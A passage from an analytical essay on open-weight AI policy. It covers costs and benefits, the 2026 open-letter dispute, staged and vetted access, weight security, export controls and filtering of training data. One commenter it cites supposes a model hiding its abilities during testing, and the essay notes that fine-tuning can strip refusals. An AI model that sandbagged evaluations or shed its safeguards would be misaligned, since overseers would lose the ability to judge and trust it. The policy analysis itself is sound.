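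The table also gives some evidence about how large a published model has to be to help research. Kimi, which includes the largest open-weight models, hardly appears. This fits one commenter's complaint, on Ryan Greenblatt's essay about open weights, that safety researchers mostly work with small models. The evidence is weak because Dunivin counted papers from every field and did not separate DeepSeek's giant models from the small ones published under the same name. Another commenter expected large open models to become more useful to safety researchers as the software for studying them improves.

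### Privacy, price and independence

Airbnb runs adapted copies of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb has paid Alibaba nothing, and running the models itself greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

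Other organisations might do more with AI if they could keep their data on their own computers. Wan and Hatgis-Kessell (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, estimated that today's models could greatly speed up at least half of the tasks in 47% of occupations. They found that, apart from the limits of chatbots themselves, the main obstacles to further time savings were privacy and companies' proprietary systems. Running a model locally helps with privacy, but someone still has to connect it to the company's systems.

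Price probably attracts more customers than privacy. Uren (2026), citing a congressional investigation, reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) describes a test of nine models on decisions about cancer treatment. Running the whole test cost $2.07 with GLM-5, an open-weight model, and $38.60 with GPT-5.5, which did no better than the best of the cheaper models. One of the three best-value models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was closed, so low prices are not unique to open weights.

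According to MIT Sloan, the researchers Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue estimate that customers would save a total of about $25 billion a year if they switched to open models wherever it made sense. They found that open models had about 90% of the performance of closed ones at release and cost 87% less to run, but processed only about 20% of the tokens on OpenRouter.

Customers might not gain that much in practice. Some who pay more may need reliability or the last 10% of performance. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use, and that closed models tended to be used for more valuable work. Open models seem to have gained ground since then. Uren reports that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models in August 2026, which excludes everyone who runs a model on their own machines. In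 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, cited lower costs when it urged lawmakers to preserve access to such models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

A downloaded model also keeps working whatever happens to its developer. In the summer of 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*), and customers who relied on them had to wait or switch to other models.

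This independence has limits. The food delivery company DoorDash told the congressional investigators that it could replace most of its Chinese models quickly, but would need six months to replace one that is built into a larger system. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and may now phase out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which ran the investigation with the House's China committee, warns that Chinese developers have begun to require commercial agreements from some large users, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. A company can keep the copies it already has, but if it needs each new version, it still depends on the developer to keep publishing.

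Defenders benefit too, as Hugging Face did when it used an open-weight model to investigate a break-in it had suffered. The model was GLM-5.2, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*.

### Who ends up with the power?

The policy writer Ben Brooks fears that workers and public agencies will come to depend on AI and have to rent it from a handful of companies. He calls this "digital feudalism" in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025). With open weights, a business can inspect a model before relying on it, adapt it, and keep using it if the developer raises its prices. As evidence of demand, Brooks notes that developers had shared more than 160,000 adapted versions of Qwen, 140,000 of Llama and 38,000 of Mistral's models by August 2025.

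These figures show that publishing weights spreads control over how people use models, but it does much less to spread the ability to make them. Among Dunivin's papers that used one model family, Qwen alone accounted for half of the open-weight choices. Brooks concedes that perhaps only a few rich companies will be able to build the most capable open models, and that they may stop releasing them. In that case, open weights would still protect people from the owner of a model they already have, but would only partly protect them from the owner of the next model.

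### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft organised an open letter in response. By Microsoft's count, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by August 3, including Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and EleutherAI.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) first argues on economic grounds that open weights let start-ups, hospitals and universities use advanced AI without training a model or paying top prices for every task. It says they also create competition among model developers, chip makers and cloud companies, and keep customers from being locked into one provider.

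The signatories admit that a developer can't control weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose prohibition, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They add that closed models are not safe by default, since thieves can breach them, users can misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. If most uses depend on a few closed models, each one is also a single point of failure. The signatories ask the government to give researchers and start-ups more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also want any protections to address "real and demonstrated harms".

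Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign, and replied on July 27. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He also thought a ban on American companies using Chinese models would be useless, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. Published weights have little to do with this, since a government might train the most dangerous model in secret. He would address the threat by keeping advanced chips out of China and stopping large-scale distillation of American models. On distillation, he differs from the signatories mainly in emphasis, because they defend the technique but accept legal action against unlawful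 copying.

Amodei wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests before release, covering the risks of cyberattacks, biological attacks and serious alignment problems. The tests would have to cover China too. He thinks the Chinese government might agree, because an AI-assisted pandemic would hurt China as well.

Amodei's main disagreement with the letter is about defence. He doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He compares that defence to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines.

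The signatories' argument about defence works best for software, where the same model can find a flaw and help repair it, although someone still has to install the repair. The argument is much weaker for biology, because a defender who learns of a new virus from a model still has to manufacture a vaccine and get it to billions of people.

Amodei's proposal leaves out what should happen to an open model that fails the tests. The developer of a closed model could add filters and monitoring and try again, but the developer of an open one has few remedies that still work once others have downloaded the model. If developers could not publish models that failed, the rule would in effect ban the most capable open models. The US government has moved the other way, telling developers over the summer that it would leave open-weight models out of its voluntary safety tests, according to The Straits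 Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

#### Who profits

Both sides' arguments suit their businesses. Nvidia sells chips, and open models widen its market beyond a few large AI developers. Cloud companies that signed can earn money by hosting models they license for free, and start-ups get cheaper models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and critics accuse it of disparaging cheaper competitors.

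OpenAI and Google signed even though they also sell closed models. But signing a letter commits them to little, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that OpenAI is said to be lobbying against open weights anyway. Amodei's opposition to a ban on Chinese models runs against Anthropic's commercial interest, as he points out. His testing rule would burden Anthropic too, although a closed developer would find the tests easier to pass.

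### Greenblatt's trade-off

Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Ryan Greenblatt later estimated, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (2025), that publishing the weights of such models would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. His estimate assumes that closed models have good safeguards. Without those safeguards, attackers could use closed models instead, and publication would add fewer deaths.

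He valued each life at $1 million to $10 million. To match the deaths, the ordinary benefits of openness would have to be worth at least $100 billion a year and perhaps $1 trillion, or about 0.1–1% of economic output. He doubted that they were worth that much. Nagle and Yue's estimate of $25 billion is a quarter of his lower figure. It leaves out the value of privacy, research and uses that nobody would pay full price for, but it includes many models that would not help with a weapon.

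Greenblatt favors publishing weights on balance because he thinks it lowers the risk of AI takeover. With open weights, outside safety researchers can retrain a model however they like, study a version that never refuses, and look at its internal workings. The public and governments also learn sooner what AI can do, which Greenblatt thinks would make them more likely to act on the danger. He acknowledges that open weights could also raise the risk, because outsiders can use them to make AI more capable.

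He guessed that the benefits of publication outweighed the harms, but he would not campaign for it. He called it "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a later risk. He also thought that a company publishing such a model would be acting unilaterally and aggressively unless an impartial, legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

His case for openness would be weaker if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, because publishing weights would then add much less. It would also be weaker if governments and companies were likely to handle later risks well, because there would then be less reason to accept deaths now.

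Greenblatt thought publishing weights would no longer be worth the risk once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms about 1.5-fold or survive unaided. He was less certain about models that could greatly speed up research into new biological weapons. He also objected to releases that reveal important training advances that leading developers don't already have. Even once models reached these levels, he was unsure that campaigning against release would help, partly because he guessed companies and governments would probably not want to publish models that capable.

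The first of these thresholds may now be close. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists examples of AI speeding up AI development, including Kimi K3, an open-weight model that designed a chip to run a small model built on its own architecture. This example falls far short of measuring a 1.5-fold speed-up, but it is the sort of work Greenblatt had in mind.

His commenters raised some dangers his estimate leaves out. One suggested that a wave of bioterrorism could worsen government decisions just when they mattered most. The same commenter pointed out that a state such as North Korea, which probably couldn't build a leading model, might be able to fine-tune one. Another worried that a model might hide its abilities during testing and that its developer would then publish it by mistake, raising the takeover risk that the release was supposed to reduce.

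### Brooks on the burden of proof

Brooks thinks governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if there is strong evidence that it poses an unacceptable risk they can't reduce by less burdensome means. He argues that people need to know how likely and how large a harm is, and also how much confidence the estimate deserves. He says nobody would accept limits on speech or electricity because of a speculative projection, and that AI is becoming just as basic.

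He also objects to treating the model as the main place to stop an attack, since banks can block suspicious payments, software companies can repair flaws, and firms that make DNA to order can screen their customers. He warns that rules which look neutral can favour closed developers, because a company that keeps its weights private can more easily comply with a licence or avoid liability for what a stranger does with a modified copy.

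In August 2025, Brooks could still say that even the best models offered bad actors only negligible advantages. That is no longer true for hacking, and there is now at least one reported attack he would have to consider. According to the House committees, a hacker who breached several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 used an open-source attack tool running on a DeepSeek model. This is the kind of evidence Brooks asked for, but it doesn't show that published weights made the difference, because the tool could have called a hosted copy.

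His rule is hardest to apply to rare disasters. When we have little confidence in an estimate, the risk could be much larger or much smaller than estimated. A government can wait for better evidence about most products and then recall them, but it can't recall published weights, so waiting is riskier.

Brooks does accept some precautions. If necessary, he says, governments could require developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with institutes such as CAISI or UK AISI, and document their reasons for publishing. This is close to Amodei's testing rule, but Brooks would mainly use the results to inform people, and he would want much more evidence than Amodei might before a release was stopped.

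### Alexander's neutrality

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander is neutral on open weights for tactical reasons. He expects open-weight AI to become unsustainable eventually, because anyone can retrain a published model to misbehave, but he would rather wait for that to become obvious than use political capital on a ban.

On the risk of takeover, he argues that the best closed models are about six months ahead of open ones. If developers learned to control those closed models, they could use them to anticipate what open models would soon do and prepare for it. For hacking, government testers have measured a lead closer to four months.

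He thinks societies are much more willing to react to disasters than to prepare for them, so he expects governments to act on misuse after the first serious AI-assisted hacks or poisonings. Bioterrorism scares him more than hacking, but he notes that the median attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks killed no one. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times more effective, and that an attack that killed two people would be enough warning. He does support acting early against a hostile superintelligence, because he thinks it would hide until it was ready.

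The main weakness in Alexander's argument, which he acknowledges, is that bioterrorism may be too rare to provide a warning in time. The chance of a warning depends heavily on how quickly effectiveness grows. Going from twice to 1,000 times as effective takes about nine doublings. Suppose that AI-assisted attacks happen at random, on average once every two years. If effectiveness doubles every four months, the nine doublings take three years, and the chance of at least one warning attack in that period is 78%. If it doubles every month, they take nine months, and the chance falls to 31%. Alexander expects attacks to become more frequent as they get easier, which would raise both probabilities, and he thinks that hacking alone would alarm governments.

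Even with better warnings, a ban passed in a panic would stop new releases but leave the models that caused the panic on people's computers. His plan therefore works only if the first models to cause a small disaster can't also cause a large one.

Alexander also has some sympathy for defenders of open weights and wants to give them the chance to prove him wrong. An open-weight model is the only kind a user can truly own, and he thinks this could decide whether people enter an AI-run economy as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

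### Facts and values

Several of these disagreements are about facts. Amodei and the signatories could test who gains more from a given model by giving it to teams of attackers and defenders, and the answer could differ between hacking and biology. Researchers could find out how often safety work needs the largest open models. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones, and call for more research. Greenblatt's conclusion depends most on the chance of an AI takeover, which is also a factual question, but nobody knows how to measure it.

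Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. Greenblatt weighs people who might die in a pandemic soon against a larger number who might die later, and neither group has agreed to the exchange. Someone could accept his arithmetic and still think that no company has the right to make that exchange. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater danger at present is the loss of innovation and liberty if the government restricts open models. Someone who values owning their AI for its own sake would still want open models even if closed ones became just as cheap and private. The House committees care about who made the model, and want to replace Chinese open models with American ones, which could not be recalled either.

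Where the burden of proof should fall depends on both the evidence and how much risk people will tolerate. Two people might agree that a particular release has between a 0.001% and a 1% chance per year of causing a pandemic. Someone following Brooks's approach would publish because the evidence is weak, while a more cautious person would wait because a 1% chance is intolerable. Better evidence would narrow the range and might settle the disagreement, but they have to decide before they have it. The letter's signatories want protections to follow demonstrated harm. That is reasonable for harms that start small, but the first clear evidence of this one might be a pandemic that kills millions of people.

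## What kinds of access lie between a private model and a public one?

A developer that can't yet tell whether a model is safe to publish can let some people use it, or let everyone use it under supervision, and decide about the weights later. The main arrangements differ in what users can do and in how much the developer can take back:

| Form of access | Who gets in | What they can do | What the developer sees and can withdraw | How it fails |
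|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use | Almost anyone with an account | Send requests and read answers | Sees requests, can close accounts | Attackers hide their purpose, and filters block harmless people |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers, sometimes after checks | Also train their own variant | Sees the training data, can delete the variant | Harmless-looking data can weaken refusals |
| Vetted use | Chosen organisations | Use abilities that the public can't | Sees requests, can end access | An insider misuses the model, or useful people can't get in |
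| Research access to weights | Approved researchers | Examine and alter the model's internals | A lot on the developer's machines, little elsewhere | Copies escape, or researchers depend on the developer's goodwill |
| Gated download | Applicants who accept the terms | Everything the weights allow | Knows who applied, can't withdraw copies | One recipient shares the file |

### GPT-2 in four steps

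OpenAI released GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in stages in 2019. The model could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. The company had built four versions and published them from smallest to largest: 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*).

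In the meantime, OpenAI monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no sign that they were doing so, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. These people seemed to understand little about the technology. OpenAI could learn much less about state agencies, which don't discuss their plans on public forums. It knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

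OpenAI gave four partner research institutions a copy of GPT-2 under a non-commercial agreement, access to a secure page for generating text from the larger versions, or both. The Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model and how to detect its output. Cornell University studied how readily people believed the text, and found that the gains in believability shrank as the model grew. This was a fairly good reason to expect little extra harm from publishing the largest version.

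Some researchers thought OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 for publicity. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, took the decision more seriously. Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that training a copy would take 80 chips for a month and cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. A foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily pay that, but many of the small groups that might help defend against it could not. He still saw some value in a delay of a few months, because security researchers also warn people about a flaw before publishing the details. He did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

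In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2. He expected someone to reproduce the model within months and conceded that the governments and corporations with the most to gain from it could build their own. But he thought that withholding it gave lawmakers a chance to respond and made researchers discuss misuse while the stakes were low. He suggested that some non-profit institutions could get the full model under contract for specific research.

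The delay did not keep the technology scarce for long, because students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 before OpenAI had published the largest version. Connor Leahy, the Munich student, who later co-founded EleutherAI, decided not to publish his copy after talking to other researchers. The Brown group published a similar model, partly to show that replication was feasible. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that withholding a model gave no lasting protection once OpenAI had described it and released a smaller version.

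GPT-2's nine-month staged release mostly provided information, which was reassuring. But releasing a model in order of size can't rule out dangers specific to the largest version. If a dangerous ability appears only in that version, nobody outside the developer will see it until after the release, which the developer can't undo. This mattered little for GPT-2, because the main worry was how convincing its text was, and that improved gradually with size.

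### GPT-3 behind an API

In 2020, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing the model's weights. OpenAI (2024) later explained in a comment to NTIA that sales would help pay for research and that the company could respond if a use turned out to be harmful. OpenAI could not predict what people would build with the model, so it preferred a kind of access that it could adjust.

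As evidence that this worked, OpenAI described an operation with Microsoft against several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The companies detected the groups, studied their activity and disrupted it. OpenAI pointed out that the companies could not have done so if the hackers had run the models on their own hardware.

A hacker banned from a closed model loses only the difference between that model and the best open one. If open models are about four months behind, the hacker can soon download an equally good model. By then, the host's information about what attackers are trying to do may be more useful than the ban.

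Hosts also have to find the attackers among many harmless users. Suppose a service has a million users, 100 of whom are planning attacks, and its filter blocks 95% of the attackers and one in 1,000 of everyone else. It will block 95 attackers and about 1,000 harmless users, so more than nine in ten of the people it blocks will be harmless. If the filter looks for hacking, many of those harmless users will be people who defend systems against it. Loosening the filter would let more attackers through, so hosts have a strong reason to find out who their users are.

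Hosting a model can widen access in one respect. Solaiman and colleagues observe in *Beyond Release* that a well-designed chat page lets people with few technical skills use a model, including malicious people who could not have set up a downloaded copy.

### Fine-tuning on the host's machines

Thinking Machines sells a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker. Customers supply the data, choose the loss function and write the program that runs the training. The company stores the weights and updates them on its own machines. Thinking Machines says this gives customers most of the benefits of openness, while the host can still monitor them, keep safeguards in place and end their access. It acknowledges that customers can do more damage with fine-tuning than with an ordinary API.

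A company that wants a model to write in its house style can get most of the benefits of open weights from a hosted model. The benefits are smaller for a hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company, or for anyone who needs the model to keep working if the service closes. If the weights can also be downloaded, the host's controls restrict only people who choose to use the hosted service.

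Inspecting customers' fine-tuning data is not enough to prevent misuse, since training on even harmless examples can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The more control customers have over the training, the less a host can tell about the resulting model from the data alone. A careful host would therefore also test each new variant before the customer can use it, and keep monitoring the customer's requests.

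### Mythos Preview and the vetted defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing, instead of selling it to the public, so that they could repair their software first.

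OpenAI had proposed something similar in its 2024 comment. It suggested that operators of critical infrastructure get early access to models that could help attackers. It compared this to giving a software company time to repair a flaw before anyone announces it.

Anthropic kept the restriction for the next model, Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters in August, describe Mythos 5 as a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Ordinary customers can use Fable 5, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5. Vetting is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, because a host that already knows a user is a bank's security team doesn't need to infer it from a few requests. OpenAI also requires organisations to register before using those of its models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

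The restriction gave defenders a head start of four to five months. By the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which in Anthropic's own comparison built complete attacks about as often as Mythos Preview. Glasswing's members found thousands of flaws, but the public benefit depends on how many the software's owners repaired, and how many users installed the repairs, before a model with similar abilities became public.

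A company that passes every check may still employ someone who misuses its account, although the host can see the requests and cut off access. Vetting probably fails more often by excluding people who should have access. *GLM-5.3*, on the German site KIberblick, mentions a commercial model that refused to analyse a flaw in an open-source program for the program's own maintainer. Volunteers like this maintain software that large companies depend on, but they may have no security department or legal team to apply for a partnership.

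Z.ai used this complaint to promote GLM-5.3. It argued that a few closed-model companies should not control advanced defensive tools, and launched an "Open Source Shield" programme that includes access to its models for defensive work. Z.ai claims, according to Axios, that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity.

A software maintainer who receives a clear report of a flaw often doesn't need to run the model that found it. A developer that keeps its model private could therefore help many small projects by scanning their code, without deciding whether to trust each maintainer with a dangerous model. This would not help a company that is responding to a break-in and has to examine malicious code on its own machines.

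### Letting researchers examine the weights

Thinking Machines wants vetted safety researchers to have "white-box" access, meaning access to a model's weights and internal calculations. It compares their work to crash-testing cars and notes that researchers discovered how shallow trained refusals are only because they could study open weights directly.

A developer can give researchers access to an unpublished model in two ways. It can give them a copy under contract, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, and trust them to keep it safe. Or it can let them work on its own machines, where it can prevent copying and log what they do. The second arrangement gives researchers less freedom, since the developer can see an unfinished study, may restrict the tools they use, and can end their access before anyone repeats the experiment. For a model too dangerous to publish, it still seems better, provided the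 contract protects the researchers' right to publish and lets others check the results.

### Gated downloads and the LLaMA leak

With a gated download, people apply for a copy of the weights, and the publisher decides whom to approve. Websites make this easy to set up. One example is Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a demonstration that copies the form Z.ai used for its security partners. Visitors must log in and accept conditions, and then someone reviews each request by hand. But once approved applicants have the weights, the publisher has no technical way to stop them passing them on.

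In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied and accepted non-commercial terms. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not take back those people had already downloaded. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. In July, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

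A leak is likely when many people have the file. If each recipient independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 1% with ten recipients and 63% with 1,000. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, calls gating unreliable because researchers share things within their circles and a publisher can't fully monitor whether they share passwords or send the files on. She still thinks gating is worth having as a barrier. It keeps out casual users until the first leak, but it can't be the reason to think a dangerous model is safe to distribute.

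### Keeping the files secure

Hosted access can fail in the same way if the weights leak or an outsider steals them. Solaiman gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image model that Stability AI intended to release in stages in 2022. The company began with hosted access, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, listed 38 ways to attack a developer and steal its weights, including bribing employees and breaking in over the network. They proposed five levels of protection, defined by the attackers that each should usually stop:

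| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Organised criminals and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

They judged that no developer could yet reach level 5 and that getting there would take years and help from national security agencies.

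The measures are often simple, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer employees access to them, and limiting how fast data can leave the developer's machines. At one megabyte per second, copying out the 753 gigabytes of GLM-5.3's 8-bit weights would take almost nine days, so staff would have a reasonable chance of noticing. The limit hardly affects ordinary service, because text answers are tiny compared with the weights.

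A developer should compare its security level with its reason for keeping a model closed. If it withholds a model because criminals could use it, but protects the files only at level 2, criminals may still get the model.

### What two weeks bought Z.ai

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights for about two weeks of security testing because the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected. Selected partners could use it in controlled environments while Z.ai strengthened the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay releasing weights.

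Reports differ on when the delay ended. In *GLM-5.3*, the Italian technology company noze dates the publication to August 25, while KIberblick dates it to August 28, so the delay lasted 11 to 14 days. KIberblick considers the delay's effect impossible to judge from outside. The safeguards that Z.ai strengthened are of limited use in a downloaded model, and Z.ai acknowledged on X that it could not control how people modified or used the public weights.

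The partners had time to find flaws but probably not to repair many of them, since security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to repair a single flaw. Z.ai also named an approximate publication date before the tests were complete, which suggests it did not expect the results to change its decision. The delay may matter more as a precedent, if other Chinese developers now find it easier to justify longer ones.

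#### The licence

GLM-5.2 and the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash both have the MIT licence, a standard text that permits almost any use, but GLM-5.3 has its own licence. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, quote the clause that distinguishes GLM-5.3's licence from the MIT licence. It applies to companies that run a "Model as a Service" business and, together with their affiliates, have revenue above $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months. Such a company "must pass Z.AI's security review" before using the model for any commercial purpose. Z.ai decides the scope and method of the review, within reason.

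GLM-5.3's licence places an extra condition on some "Model as a Service" businesses. Everyone else may run, modify, share and sell the model much as they could under the MIT licence. According to noze, a "Model as a Service" business lets outsiders run or fine-tune a model with meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data. The definition excludes finished products that build the model into particular features, and services that only relay requests to another host. The condition would cover Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud business but not a small start-up. It still keeps GLM-5.3 from meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, as noze points out.

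Brand and Lambert mainly object that the licence never defines "affiliates", which creates uncertainty for companies with complicated ownership. The Chinese version uses a term that Chinese law does define. They also see a wider change, with leading Chinese developers adding restrictions while Google and Meta have moved to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. For its M3 model, MiniMax, another Chinese company, prohibits some uses and requires commercial agreements above a revenue threshold.

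The clause could improve safety if Z.ai made the largest hosts screen requests before offering the model, but users could switch to a smaller host that needs no review. The clause also gives Z.ai bargaining power over American cloud companies, so the word "security" is weak evidence of its purpose.

### What governments can still reach

Governments have a lot of power over hosted models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes an order that the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic on June 12, 2026. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

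Controls that apply only to closed models can push customers towards open ones. The South China Morning Post reported that Z.ai announced the full release of GLM-5.2 shortly after Anthropic's suspension, and that shares in Z.ai's parent company closed almost 33% higher.

After a model is published, a government can still order hosts in its territory to drop it, check their customers' identities or screen requests. These orders would affect most users of the largest models, because few people can run such models themselves. But they would miss some determined individuals who run a model on their own computers and so leave no record with any host. KIberblick lists compressed copies of GLM-5.3 as small as 217 gigabytes, though copies that small lose a lot of quality. By its calculation, a Mac with 512 gigabytes of memory, which costs a little over €10,000, could just about load a better copy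 of 467 gigabytes.

KIberblick doubts that the release helped attackers much, since anyone who can afford a €10,000 machine could already pay $20 for access to a hosted model. That is a good point about cost, but someone planning a serious attack might gladly pay the higher price to avoid being watched.

Limits on chip sales work more slowly. They don't affect chips people already own, but they restrict how many copies of a model a hostile group can run at once and how soon a developer can train the next one. American limits also don't cover every suitable chip. According to noze, GLM-5.3 came with instructions for running it on Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

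Large commercial users are the easiest to control because they usually obey the law and keep records. A government can forbid them to use a model, or refuse to buy from companies that use it. Since attackers don't usually obey the law, these measures do little to stop them, though they could reduce a country's dependence on foreign models. The government would still have little control over private copies, modified versions under new names, and criminals abroad.

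#### China's position

The Chinese government can act earlier on Chinese models than any other government can, because it can stop its companies from publishing them. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them. Webster disagrees with observers who thought President Xi Jinping had settled China's policy in a July speech, when he called for encouraging open source and openness. Xi put openness first among four views on international AI development, but the second was about risk awareness, security and controllability, and he ended by calling for better protection against loss of control. The phrase about openness also dates from a 2017 national plan, before large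 language models existed.

Publishing weights helps China by putting its technology into products around the world, undercutting American developers' prices, and possibly bringing business to Chinese cloud companies. Chinese start-ups also lack the chips to serve many customers while training their next models, and publishing the weights lets other companies serve those customers. Tighter American limits on chips could therefore slow Chinese developers while giving them another reason to publish.

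Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to stop releases, because the government already checks identities and monitors communication online. He thinks it entirely possible that cyberattacks on Chinese interests would do so. If so, the government might act only after someone had used a published model against China.

### Who decides whom to trust?

Under any arrangement short of full publication, someone has to decide who gets access, usually the company that owns the model. The company may favour large customers and friendly researchers, or exclude critics and competitors. Solaiman points out that gating access lets the developer make critical decisions that add to its power.

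*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) notes that outside auditors may worry about losing early access if they publish unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, which would also bring in a wider range of users and reveal more of the ways a model can go wrong.

A board would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but it would have to work quickly. OpenAI's agreements with its GPT-2 partners took extensive negotiation, and a board that needed two months to approve a hospital would use up half of a four-month head start. General rules could be faster. For example, they could entitle anyone who maintains software with more than a certain number of users to have it scanned, and give applicants who are refused direct access written reasons and a chance to appeal.

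Governments could make these decisions, and they know more than companies about some threats. But the American order of June 12 excluded people by nationality, whether they were attackers or defenders. A German hospital's security team would have lost its access even if a neutral board had approved the team the day before.

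## Can a model be made safe to publish?

Developers would have much less need to restrict access if they could publish a model that stayed unable to help with an attack even after others had trained it further. Researchers call this property tamper resistance, and usually measure it by how much further training it takes to bring the model to a chosen level of dangerous ability. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic goal is to make this so laborious that few people manage it.

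Trained refusals do not make a model safe to publish, because they are easy to remove and the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. For example, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model that refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but that figure applies only to the model as released. If a model never learned the dangerous material, an attacker has to teach it, which should take more text, time and expertise than removing refusals.

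### Keeping dangerous biology out of the corpus

The fullest test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in how much biology text the team had removed from the training data.

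The filter has up to two stages. First, a program searches each document for terms that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. About 92% of the documents in the main corpus contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small classifier can then read the rest and decide which to remove. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

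The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document that the word search flags. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main corpus and 9.36% of those used for the last 50 billion tokens of training. A milder version used the classifier on that last collection and removed 4.96% of it. The strictest version removes a lot of harmless text because its word list includes terms such as "pathogen".

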